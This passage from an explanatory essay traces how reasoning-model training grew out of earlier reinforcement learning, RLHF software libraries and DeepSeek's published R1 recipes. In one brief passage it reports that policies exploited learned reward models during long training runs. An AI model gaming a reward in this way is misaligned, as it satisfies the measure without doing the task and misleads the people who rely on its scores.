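| MIXER | recurrent network, 256 units | BLEU, translation | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Self-critical training | recurrent network, 512 units | CIDEr, captions (team's own test) | 90.9 | 106.3 |
| Neural Symbolic Machines | recurrent network, 50 units | F1, database questions | none (learned only from rewards) | 69.0 |
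| Seq2SQL | recurrent network, 200 units | correct query results | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| CodeRL | CodeT5, 770 million parameters | APPS, first attempt | 2.00% | 2.20% |
| STaR | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | GSM8K | 5.8% (tuned on answers) | 10.7% |
| TRICE | PaLM 2-M | GSM8K | 58.6% (tuned on written solutions) | 74.7% |

None of these seven systems used code written for RLHF or a reward model trained on human preferences. The first three were finished before Christiano and colleagues published. The later teams could have borrowed from RLHF, but they built on REINFORCE, expert iteration and older statistical methods.

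### From AlphaZero to AlphaProof

A separate line of work came from board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the result of the game as its only reward. Its network proposes moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. Anthony, Tian and Barber described the same loop in 2017 under the name expert iteration, and Zelikman and colleagues name it as an inspiration for STaR. They also cite a February 2022 paper in which an OpenAI team used expert iteration to train a language model on proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

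AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model and used Lean to check proofs. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs and trained its language model on each one that Lean accepted. This process ran for weeks on millions of problems. During the contest, AlphaProof trained further on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

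AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four problems they got right. One problem took minutes and others took up to three days, while human contestants have nine hours in total. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Google DeepMind announced this on 25 July 2024, seven weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. AlphaProof's reward did not use human preferences, and its algorithm came from game-playing systems. The only likely link to RLHF is the translator, a Gemini model, because Google also uses preference training on those. AlphaProof is the best evidence that a laboratory could train a language model on checked answers at large scale, with striking results, without taking its method from RLHF. However, it wrote only Lean,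 so it was not a general reasoning model. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the team's later paper, the researchers also reported limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

### Why none became a general reasoning model

Lambert gives two reasons why the work before o1 did not lead to models like R1. Some methods did not scale as far, and others improved mathematics or code at the expense of the model's other abilities. The papers also show a simpler reason, which is that hardly anyone was trying to build a general model. Seq2SQL could write only SQL queries. STaR trained a new model for each dataset. TRICE kept PaLM 2's weights fixed and adjusted only a set of numbers placed in front of each prompt.

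The answers were also short. MIXER wrote translations of at most 25 words, Neural Symbolic Machines wrote programs of at most three expressions, and CodeRL stopped at 512 tokens. Reasoning models write far more, and Lambert calls the ability to handle long texts a prerequisite for them. Training on correct answers did not lengthen the reasoning in STaR either. Its solutions to GSM8K problems had the same number of calculation steps as the human solutions a little over half the time, and usually had fewer when the numbers differed. Its training started from short human examples and sampled with little randomness. When the team sampled with more randomness, the model more often reached right answers through bad reasoning, and training on those solutions made it worse.

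The most common explanation is that base models were too weak until about 2024. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and the early models almost never solved hard ones. CodeRL's starting model solved 0.3% of the competition-level problems on the first attempt. If the chance of success were the same for every problem, a group of 16 answers would contain a correct one less than 5% of the time.

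Failures in the older papers fit this explanation. MIXER needed a network that could already write sentences. STaR worked with GPT-J, but GPT-2 could not get started even on addition. The STaR method reached 10.7% on GSM8K with GPT-J in 2022 and 53.5% with PaLM 2-M in 2023. The comparison isn't clean, because one team trained all the model's weights and the other trained only a prompt, but that difference is unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

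The PaLM result also makes 2024 look less like a fixed threshold for when base models became good enough for this training. Training on checked answers already worked well for school problems with PaLM 2, which came out in May 2023. How good a base model has to be depends on the problems, and models were probably good enough for school arithmetic at least a year before they were good enough for competition mathematics.

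### Experiments that change the starting model

A better test is to keep the training the same and change the model. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using the same algorithm, problems and reward. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

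The team traced the gap to habits the models had before this training began. Qwen already tended to check its results and to back up after a dead end, while Llama seldom did either. When the team first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples showing these habits, the same reinforcement learning raised its performance to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Further pretraining on mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits, also closed the gap.

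This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, though it comes from one game and two small models. Both models came out in September 2024 and were about the same size, so the difference comes from the text they had learned from. A model can therefore be "too weak" because of its training text, and not only because it is old or small. A team with an older model might have been able to supply the missing habits with a few examples, if it had known which habits to look for.

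Xiaomi's 2025 technical report on MiMo offers similar evidence on a larger scale. To build a base model suited to reinforcement learning, Xiaomi raised the share of mathematics and code in pretraining and added synthetic reasoning text. It then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on checkable problems. Xiaomi reports better results than similar training produced on 32-billion-parameter base models, and concludes that much of what reinforcement learning achieves depends on potential built up in pretraining. Because Xiaomi changed many things at once, the report can't show which of them mattered. Some of the synthetic text also came from existing reasoning models, which nobody had in 2022.

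Yang Yue and colleagues went further in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models were clearly ahead with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. The team concluded that RLVR, as then practised, mostly made a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach, and narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all.

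If that is right, RLVR on a model from 2022 could have done little more than make it more reliable. But the measure has a weakness on mathematics problems, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Longer training can also change the result. In *ProRL*, published a few weeks later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Because the starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, the experiment shows that long training can add abilities to a model that already reasons, but it is much weaker evidence about what such training would have done for GPT-J.

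These experiments support the claim that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can do. They support a particular date less strongly, since all of them used models from 2024 or later. A direct test would be to train a 2022 base model with a 2025 recipe.

The base-model explanation mostly counts against the idea that reasoning models needed RLHF, since pretraining on longer texts and more mathematics and code did not require human preferences.

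### Two views of where the method came from

David Silver and Richard Sutton see reasoning models as a return to an older tradition. Silver led the AlphaZero work and co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which the MIXER and captioning papers both cite. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero learned by acting in games. In the era of human data, language models learned from what people had written and preferred. In the third era, which they say is coming, systems learn mainly from their own experience.

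In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton grant that human data gave AI a breadth that the game-playing systems never had, but they argue that the field lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself in the process. They partly blame RLHF, because a rater judges an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it, so the model can't learn to prefer ideas that are better than the rater realizes. Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million of its own.

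Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm, the environment, and the priors, meaning what the system knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades mainly on the algorithm and hardly thought about priors, and he argues that they had the order of importance backwards. OpenAI built environments for games and computer tasks in the 2010s and trained systems that did well in them, but the skills did not carry over to new tasks. Yao argues that these systems lacked the general knowledge a model acquires from language and the option to reason in words before acting. Once both were in place, he says, the choice of algorithm became almost trivial.

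The record before o1 fits Yao's account better than Silver and Sutton's on one point. Every team that trained on text either started from a model that had learned by imitation or, like Liang and colleagues, had to find good examples for it to imitate. Even AlphaProof needed a pretrained language model, although AlphaZero had managed without human games. Silver and Sutton better explain why a fixed, checkable reward could take a system past its human examples. Neither account gives RLHF a large role. Silver and Sutton treat it as a detour, and Yao treats pretraining as the decisive ingredient.

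### What a long pedigree leaves open

Even if this history is accurate, reasoning models may still have owed a good deal to RLHF. An idea can be public for years before anyone makes it work on a large model, and the people who do may have learned how from other work, such as RLHF.

Model size lends this reply some support. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO on a language model with 774 million parameters. Three years later, the main CodeRL model was no larger, and the biggest that Le and colleagues tried had 6 billion. That same year, Ouyang and colleagues used PPO on GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In this record, the people who had experience with reinforcement learning on very large language models were training on human preferences. The gains also support the reply, since a reader in 2022 who compared CodeRL's improvement of 0.2 percentage points with InstructGPT's success would have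 had little reason to favor unit tests.

AlphaProof shows there was another way to reach large scale, but its team could judge success by Lean proofs alone. A company that wants one model to solve hard problems and also answer everyday questions has to train it on correct answers while keeping its other abilities intact. Lambert credits most of the innovation in RLVR to work on this problem, which RLHF teams had been working on since Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty in 2019.

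## The software: libraries built for human feedback and what reasoning training changed

Ziegler and colleagues could take the KL penalty from a published formula, but no published software could train a large language model with it. Paul Christiano, who worked on that project and later led the team, has recalled that OpenAI's language-model work in 2018 and 2019 required significant infrastructure because GPT-2 was still being developed. The software is a better candidate than the algorithm for something reasoning training really inherited from human-feedback training, because the programs that ran the algorithm on models with billions of parameters took years to write.

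### One iteration of the training loop

RLHF and RLVR repeat the same training cycle. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed one cycle of PPO with a learned reward model on 1,024 prompts. It took just under eight minutes with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 16 GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in AI training).

1. The policy writes an answer to every prompt, one token at a time (263 seconds).
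2. The reward model reads each finished answer and returns a score. In RLVR, a program checks the answer instead.
3. The frozen reference model computes the probability it would have given each token, which the KL penalty requires. The critic makes its predictions at this stage too. Scoring and these calculations together took 33 seconds, since a network can process a finished text in a single pass.
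4. The training program computes the advantages and updates the policy and the critic (171 seconds).
5. The program copies the new weights to the engine that generates text, so that the next batch comes from the updated policy (4 seconds).

The same cycle still appears in *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents can speed up training and serving systems. A complete step in the benchmark consists of rollouts, weight synchronization and passes through the old policy or the reference model.

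All of this is easy with a small network. But a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the A100, a standard GPU of the period, holds at most 80. Training also needs gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which bring the total to around a terabyte. PPO with a reward model uses four networks and trains two of them. Engineers have to split the networks across dozens of GPUs and get the right data to each GPU at the right time.

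Generation and training also work best with the model split across GPUs in different ways. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Splitting the model into eight pieces can work well for training, while generation is faster with four copies of two pieces each. This is because producing one token takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory. In one of the paper's tests, generating with two pieces instead of eight cut the time by 60%. Switching between the two splits means rearranging the weights in every iteration. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that involves moving 140 gigabytes, which could take up to 36% of the iteration in an earlier system that kept the two stages on separate GPUs.

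According to Sheng and colleagues, older general reinforcement learning frameworks such as RLlib handled networks of a few hundred megabytes at most. RLHF teams had a practical reason to support larger networks, and their libraries were the first widely used ones to do so.

These libraries were built on existing tools, though. vLLM, which generates text in many of them, is a program for serving language models to users. DeepSpeed and Megatron came from pretraining. Ray, which schedules work across machines, came from a Berkeley group that designed it partly for older kinds of reinforcement learning. HybridFlow consists of about 12,000 lines of Python on top of such tools. RLHF mostly contributed ways to coordinate where and when each network runs and to move weights quickly between layouts.

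### From preference training to checkable answers

The code that OpenAI released with the Ziegler paper, lm-human-preferences, ran on the smallest GPT-2. A year later Leandro von Werra began TRL, now maintained by the company Hugging Face, basing its structure largely on OpenAI's PPO code. An early TRL example rewarded GPT-2 for writing film reviews that a fixed classifier judged positive, so users could already use a reward that involved no preference data. At the end of January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, TRL gained a GRPO trainer that accepts reward functions written in Python. Hugging Face used it for Open-R1, its attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's recipe in the open.

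Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) had the narrower aim of making ChatGPT-like models cheap to train. Its main contribution was a hybrid engine that switches one model between generation and training modes. The best-known open reasoning projects used its successors instead.

One of those was OpenRLHF, which a group of mostly Chinese developers open-sourced in August 2023. They placed the four networks on separate GPUs and used vLLM for generation. With a 70-billion-parameter model, OpenRLHF ran 2.3 times as fast as a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned, and copying the weights took 112 seconds instead of 1,158. Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper covered only human feedback and related preference methods. By January 2025, according to OpenRLHF's news list, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had used the library to reproduce R1-Zero's training on small models.

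OpenRLHF users need to change little to switch from human-feedback training to reasoning training. According to the library's *Quick Start*, they can skip SFT and the reward model and instead supply a short Python function that returns a score. They put the function's path in `reward.remote_url`, the same option that can hold a reward model's network address. The launch command is still `train_ppo_ray`, even in the guide's first example, which trains on mathematics with a relative of REINFORCE and no critic.

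HybridFlow came from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, which released the code as veRL. Sheng and colleagues presented it as an RLHF framework and tested it on up to 128 A100s. With PPO, it processed on average 3.67 times as many tokens per second as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times as many as OpenRLHF, and 12.5 times as many as NeMo-Aligner, NVIDIA's RLHF library. Across all algorithms and model sizes, the speedups ranged from 1.5 to 20.6 times. The largest was over a version of NeMo-Aligner that lacked a standard cache for generation and so repeated much of its computation for each new token.

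Such figures date quickly, and each team publishes the comparison that its own library wins. *ReaL* (2024) reports up to 3.58 times the throughput of four rivals, including veRL. A second *OpenRLHF* paper (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) then reports average speedups over veRL of 1.22 to 1.68 on long reasoning answers, depending on model size, but the timings it lists work out to averages of 1.15 to 1.39. Whichever library was ahead, the computing time the loop needed fell several-fold in about two years, and most of that work was done for human feedback.

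Sheng and colleagues also anticipated the shift to reasoning. Their paper appeared in September 2024, the same month as o1-preview, and includes a paragraph on moving "from alignment to reasoning". They write that for code or mathematics, a sandbox or a checking function can replace the reward model, and the user calls it from the same place in the script. The script for PPO takes eight lines, and an algorithm without a critic takes fewer. Within days of R1's release, a Berkeley group used veRL to build TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1-Zero's method. ByteDance and Tsinghua University used veRL in March 2025 for DAPO, a much larger open recipe.

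Two other libraries needed more than a new function. NVIDIA added GRPO to a development branch of NeMo-Aligner and used it to train its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models, but replaced the library with a new one, NeMo RL, in 2025. The Tsinghua researchers behind ReaLHF, the code for the ReaL paper, then built AReaL with a team at Ant Group. They started from the ReaLHF code and rebuilt the system around asynchronous generation.

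| Library | First public | Original purpose | Route to checkable rewards | Reasoning projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-human-preferences | 2019 | preference training of GPT-2 | none | none |
| TRL | 2020 | PPO on small language models | new trainer, January 2025 | Open-R1 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 2023 | cheap ChatGPT-style training | no major role | none well known |
| OpenRLHF | 2023 | RLHF on models of 70 billion parameters and more | a Python function, by January 2025 | Hong Kong reproduction of R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero |
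| NeMo-Aligner | 2023 | RLHF on NVIDIA's software | development branch, then NeMo RL | Llama-Nemotron |
| ReaLHF | 2024 | RLHF | AReaL, 2025 | AReaL's own models |
| veRL (HybridFlow) | 2024 | RLHF | a Python function, described in the 2024 paper | TinyZero, DAPO |

Open-Reasoner-Zero was one of the first fully open R1-style runs, with published code, data and weights. Hu and colleagues, who develop OpenRLHF, wrote in 2025 that the developers of Open-Reasoner-Zero, veRL, slime and Alibaba's ROLL had all acknowledged their library. This is the team's own account of its influence, but the papers' author lists support it. Xibin Wu is an author of both the first OpenRLHF paper and HybridFlow. Two other authors of that OpenRLHF paper also moved to later projects. Zilin Zhu led the development of slime, and Weixun Wang became the first author of the ROLL paper. So people who had built RLHF software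 brought a fair amount of know-how to these other libraries, whether or not they copied any code.

By spring 2025 researchers hardly distinguished tools for human-feedback training from tools for reasoning training. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reasoning in models that handle images, lists Open-R1 and other reproductions of R1 under RLHF frameworks. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) names OpenRLHF among the frameworks that helped researchers replicate long chains of thought.

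### Answers of 15,000 tokens

The user's script changed little, but the workload changed much more. Sheng and colleagues fixed every answer in their benchmark at 1,024 tokens because some rival systems might have handled uneven lengths poorly. This was a reasonable simplification for RLHF, where most answers were short, but it leaves out the main difficulty of reasoning training. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that its reasoning model's answers averaged 14,628 tokens during reinforcement learning, with a limit of about 32,000.

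Uneven answer lengths waste a lot of computing. Suppose a GPU generates four answers side by side, and they come to 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. If it has to finish all four before it starts new ones, 64% of its capacity goes unused. The Olmo team put its own waste from this kind of batching at up to 54%. The remedy is continuous batching, which starts a new answer as soon as an old one ends. The technique came from the software that serves chatbots, where users' requests caused the same problem.

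Long answers slow training even when they are all similar in length. In the 2025 OpenRLHF tests, raising the length limit from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens made a training step with a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 times as long. Generation took 56% of the cycle in the 2024 timings above, but Hu and colleagues say it often takes more than 90% for long reasoning answers.

Binary rewards can also make it impossible to predict how many answers an update will need, a number that was almost always known in advance in RLHF. The Olmo team discards groups in which all the answers pass or all fail, since they give GRPO no training signal, and keeps sampling until the batch is full again.

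### Generating while training

RLHF systems tended to give generation a modest share of the hardware. In the 2024 test with the 7-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues assigned 4 of their 16 GPUs to generation and 8 to the two networks in training. Reasoning runs give generation the larger share. It used about five times as much compute as training did for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. The training GPUs still spent 75% of their time waiting for answers.

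*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar ratios of 3.9 to 5.4 generating GPUs per training GPU for a far larger run. The run had about 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million rollouts in about four weeks. If all the GPUs were busy throughout, it used a little over twice as much GPU time as the model's pretraining. An inefficient loop is a serious expense at that scale, which it often wasn't in RLHF.

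The obvious way to reduce the waiting is to keep generating with slightly old weights during the update. OpenRLHF added this asynchronous mode in May 2025. One setting loads new weights mid-answer, so a single answer can contain tokens from two versions of the policy. OpenRLHF's documentation warns that asynchronous training can be less stable and recommends it only for users who need the speed and have checked that their runs converge. AReaL reports that its fully asynchronous system more than doubled training speed in the best case.

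Work outside reasoning research had already developed parts of this approach. DeepMind's IMPALA, a 2018 system that learned video games, used many copies of the policy to generate experience for a central learner and corrected for stale data. In October 2024, before R1, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues published an asynchronous form of RLHF that trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster. RLHF teams were already moving in this direction, and long answers made the change urgent.

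### Sandboxes, tools and desktops

Running a reward model takes one pass through a network on a GPU. Testing a program the policy wrote requires an isolated environment, CPUs to run it on, and time limits in case it never stops. A single test at the end of an answer can still replace the reward model at the same point in the training software, as Sheng and colleagues expected.

It fits less well once the model uses tools. The policy may then act and read the result dozens of times before it earns a reward. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes training a model to operate a desktop computer, with some attempts lasting more than 40 minutes. The desktops need processors, memory and virtual machines, while the model needs GPUs, so the developers manage the two pools of hardware separately. They also don't make quick attempts wait for slow ones. The Beam run spread its sandboxes over more than 20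 computing clusters in four regions. The RLHF libraries of 2023 did not prepare teams to manage such long attempts or the extra hardware they need.

The interface for training tool-using agents comes, at least in outline, from older reinforcement learning. In OpenRLHF, the user writes two functions, `reset`, which starts a task, and `step`, which takes the model's action and returns the result and any reward. OpenAI's Gym, a 2016 toolkit for training agents on games and simulated robots, made these names standard. RLHF on language models had mostly dropped this interface because its episodes usually ended after one answer.

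### Two engines and two sets of probabilities

A subtler problem comes from the RLHF libraries. To make generation fast, their developers used one program to write the answers and another to train the model on them. Given identical weights, the two programs should assign each token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly because the programs round numbers and order their calculations differently.

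PPO and GRPO depend on a ratio of probabilities, so an error in those probabilities distorts the update. Suppose the generation engine samples a token with a probability of 0.10 but the training engine assigns it 0.08. The token then appears more often than the training engine's probability implies, and the update gives it too much weight. The correction multiplies the token's contribution by 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. OpenRLHF (2025) added this correction in a release of 6 August 2025. To stop a few extreme tokens from dominating the update, the library can keep the factor within limits (0.5 and 5 in its example settings) or drop tokens whose factors fall outside them. Truncating such factors is also an old technique, and IMPALA did something similar.

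Lambert describes another fix from the Chinese company MiniMax. While training the M1 model in 2025, the company's researchers traced much of the disagreement to the network's last layer, which ran in low precision. Running that layer in 32-bit numbers brought the two engines' results back into agreement.

OpenRLHF had used separate engines since well before the reasoning boom, so the mismatch must have been present in RLHF runs too. It probably did less damage there, since answers were shorter and runs were gentler. Teams that inherited the two-engine design got the mismatch along with the speed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the disagreement between trainer and sampler as an example of a problem that standard reinforcement learning books do not cover. It reports runs on one or a few GPUs, so the problem is not limited to the largest projects.

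### Libraries written for reasoning and agents

By mid-2025 developers had begun to write libraries mainly for reasoning and tool use. Three of the best known are SkyRL from Berkeley, prime-rl from the start-up Prime Intellect, and slime, which the Chinese company Zhipu uses for its GLM models. The first versions of SkyRL and prime-rl appeared in May 2025, less than four months after R1, and slime followed that summer.

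slime, SkyRL and prime-rl all kept the basic cycle of generating, scoring, updating and copying weights, the separation between a serving engine and a training engine, and losses from the PPO and GRPO family. A separate reward model and critic were no longer standard. New work in each library went into the part that RLHF had needed least. slime connects training to a flexible system for producing data, SkyRL concentrates on long tasks with many turns, and Prime Intellect designed prime-rl for asynchronous training on GPUs spread around the world.

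The speed of this work is only limited evidence that RLHF software saved reasoning teams little time, because all three teams had earlier work to draw on. SkyRL's first version ran on top of veRL, and slime's main developer had already worked on OpenRLHF. prime-rl is better evidence, since Prime Intellect came to it from distributed pretraining and designed it for a purpose that the RLHF libraries did not serve. If a small company can write a usable library in a few months, the field might have reached the same point only a few months later without OpenRLHF and veRL. But even prime-rl's developers could read several working examples before they started and use vLLM ready-made, so a team without any predecessors would have needed at least a few months.

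### Open repositories and closed laboratories

Lambert counts mature tools and recipes among the reasons reinforcement learning now works on language models, along with better base models and clean rewards. This is convincing for the open projects, which had a tested training loop on the day R1 came out. Several had results within days or weeks. Without the RLHF libraries, a small university group would have had to write the distributed code first, and TinyZero would not have appeared in January.

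However, these projects came after o1 and R1 had proved that reasoning training worked, so they are evidence of how it spread but not of what made the first reasoning models possible. DeepSeek trained R1 on its own system, and OpenAI has not published the software behind o1. Open libraries may even give the wrong impression of the closed laboratories, which had engineers to write their own systems and could have built on pretraining code instead.

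Reuse is also much better evidence that the libraries were convenient than that they were needed. A developer who can turn an RLHF library into an RLVR library with one Python function will do so even if the alternative would have taken only a month. STaR alternated between sampling and ordinary fine-tuning in 2022 without any reinforcement learning library, and anyone could have done the same on a larger scale with vLLM and a pretraining framework. That would have been slower and clumsier than PPO or GRPO, and nobody has shown how well it would have worked.

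OpenAI built both InstructGPT and o1, so it is where reusing software could have mattered most for the arrival of reasoning models. No public repository shows how much code the two projects shared.

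## Published training recipes: DeepSeek, Tülu 3 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek, the Allen Institute for AI and Moonshot AI have published far more about their training than OpenAI has. By January 2025, all three had trained large models on problems with checkable answers. Their papers give enough settings and intermediate scores to trace individual parts, such as the KL penalty or the critic, from human-feedback training to reasoning training.

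### DeepSeekMath and its learned reward

In GRPO's first published run, in February 2024, a neural network scored the answers. Shao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on worked solutions. They trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, and sampled 64 answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a set of Chinese school problems not used in this stage of training.

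The team trained the network on labels from automatic checks rather than human comparisons of answers, which makes it a learned verifier. They followed a method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model finishes a partial solution many times and a program labels the latest step by how often the continuations reach the known answer. As in RLHF, the team trained a network on the labels and the policy learned from that network.

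Shao and colleagues had some evidence for training a network to predict correctness even when the correct answers were available. On a smaller model, they compared GRPO with a simpler method that samples answers from the current policy, keeps those with the right result and fine-tunes on them. GRPO did better, and they credited its graded scores, which let it reward some answers more than others and penalize bad ones. But the comparison changed both the algorithm and the reward, so it can't show that a learned reward beats a plain correctness check within GRPO.

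Other results also suggested that better reward models would help. Scoring every step worked better than scoring only the end of a solution, and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers brought a further gain. The paper closes with three directions for research on rewards, all concerning neural reward models. So in early 2024, the group that would build R1 expected progress to come from neural reward models, which R1-Zero did not use.

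Shao and colleagues also found that training made the model's most common answer correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. Yue and colleagues reported a similar result for RLVR a year later.

### One algorithm for reasoning and preferences

DeepSeek-V2, a general chat model, came out in May 2024, four months before o1-preview. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO in two stages. The first stage used mathematics and code problems, and a reward model trained on known answers and compiler results scored the model's answers. In the second stage, the reward combined a helpfulness model, a safety model and a set of rules. The software had the features that the open RLHF libraries were developing at the time: it split the model differently for training and generation, used vLLM to generate the answers, and could move idle networks out of GPU memory.

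For V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek changed the rewards. A rule scored any answer that a rule could check. If a question had a free-form reference answer, a reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing and other requests with no reference answer, the reward model scored the response directly. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering, so DeepSeek was already combining preference rewards and checks under GRPO before R1 appeared.

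DeepSeek released V3 before R1, but each model contributed to the other's training. V3's engineers used an internal version of R1 to produce V3's reasoning examples for SFT. That version was accurate but wordy and badly formatted, so they trained specialist models to combine its accuracy with a shorter style, and used the specialists to write the examples. The R1 team later used V3 to clean up reasoning, judge answers and supply ordinary chat data.

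Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstruct how eight research projects developed from what the researchers wrote or confirmed. They trace R1 to GRPO on mathematics after SFT, through three rounds of revision and two abandoned branches. In their account, the outside evidence that changed the project came from DeepSeek's own earlier work and four experimental results. The author lists are consistent with this, since about half of R1's 18 core contributors had worked on DeepSeekMath. One of them, Junxiao Song, proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics.

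### R1-Zero, trained from the base model

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained the V3 base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference data. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs.

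On the 2024 AIME, the American school exam on which o1 had scored 74%, R1-Zero went from 15.6% before training to 77.9% after it. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 the team doubled the length limit, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

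The algorithm had the same name as in DeepSeekMath, but the settings had moved a long way from RLHF practice.

| Setting | DeepSeekMath, 2024 | R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, after SFT | 671 billion parameters, base model |
| Reward | network trained on automatic labels | rules for accuracy and format |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
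| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The KL penalty changed most. Its weight in R1-Zero was one-fortieth of its weight in DeepSeekMath, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model, which RLHF keeps fixed, with the latest policy. There were about 25 replacements over 10,400 steps, so the penalty discouraged sudden changes but did not limit how far the policy could move overall. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy trained for thousands of steps may need to end up far from where it began. The usual RLHF form of the penalty also adds up over tokens, so it can discourage long answers.

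Clipping changed almost as much, and a setting copied from RLHF would have been wrong. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, the team set $\varepsilon$ to 10, whereas PPO users commonly choose 0.2. With 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops rising at 0.012. With 10, it can reach 0.11. The lower limit disappears, because $1-10$ is negative and a ratio of probabilities can't fall below zero. According to the paper, a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

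R1-Zero is the best single piece of evidence that a model can reason well without having gone through preference training, though the evidence is not perfectly clean. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic text in V3's pretraining data, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up some reasoning habits from chatbots that had gone through RLHF, and the paper doesn't estimate how much this helped. Even so, chatbot text in the pretraining data is a much weaker link to preference training than starting from a model that had been through it.

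### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English while reasoning, was hard to read and did poorly on general requests. DeepSeek tried to fix these problems in R1 without losing the reasoning ability, using four training stages that alternate between imitation and reinforcement learning. The paper reports the model's scores after each stage. In the table, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ArenaHard uses GPT-4 to compare open-ended answers.

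| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | rules only, from the base model | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After stage 1 | SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | reinforcement learning with rules | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After stage 3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
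| R1 (stage 4) | rules plus preference reward models | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Stage 1 began with R1-Zero's solutions. The team kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for product reasons, because users like reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud. Training on these examples improved the model's instruction following but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset.

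Stage 2 recovered most of those points using the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero, plus a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. With this added reward, a program scores a human preference directly. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

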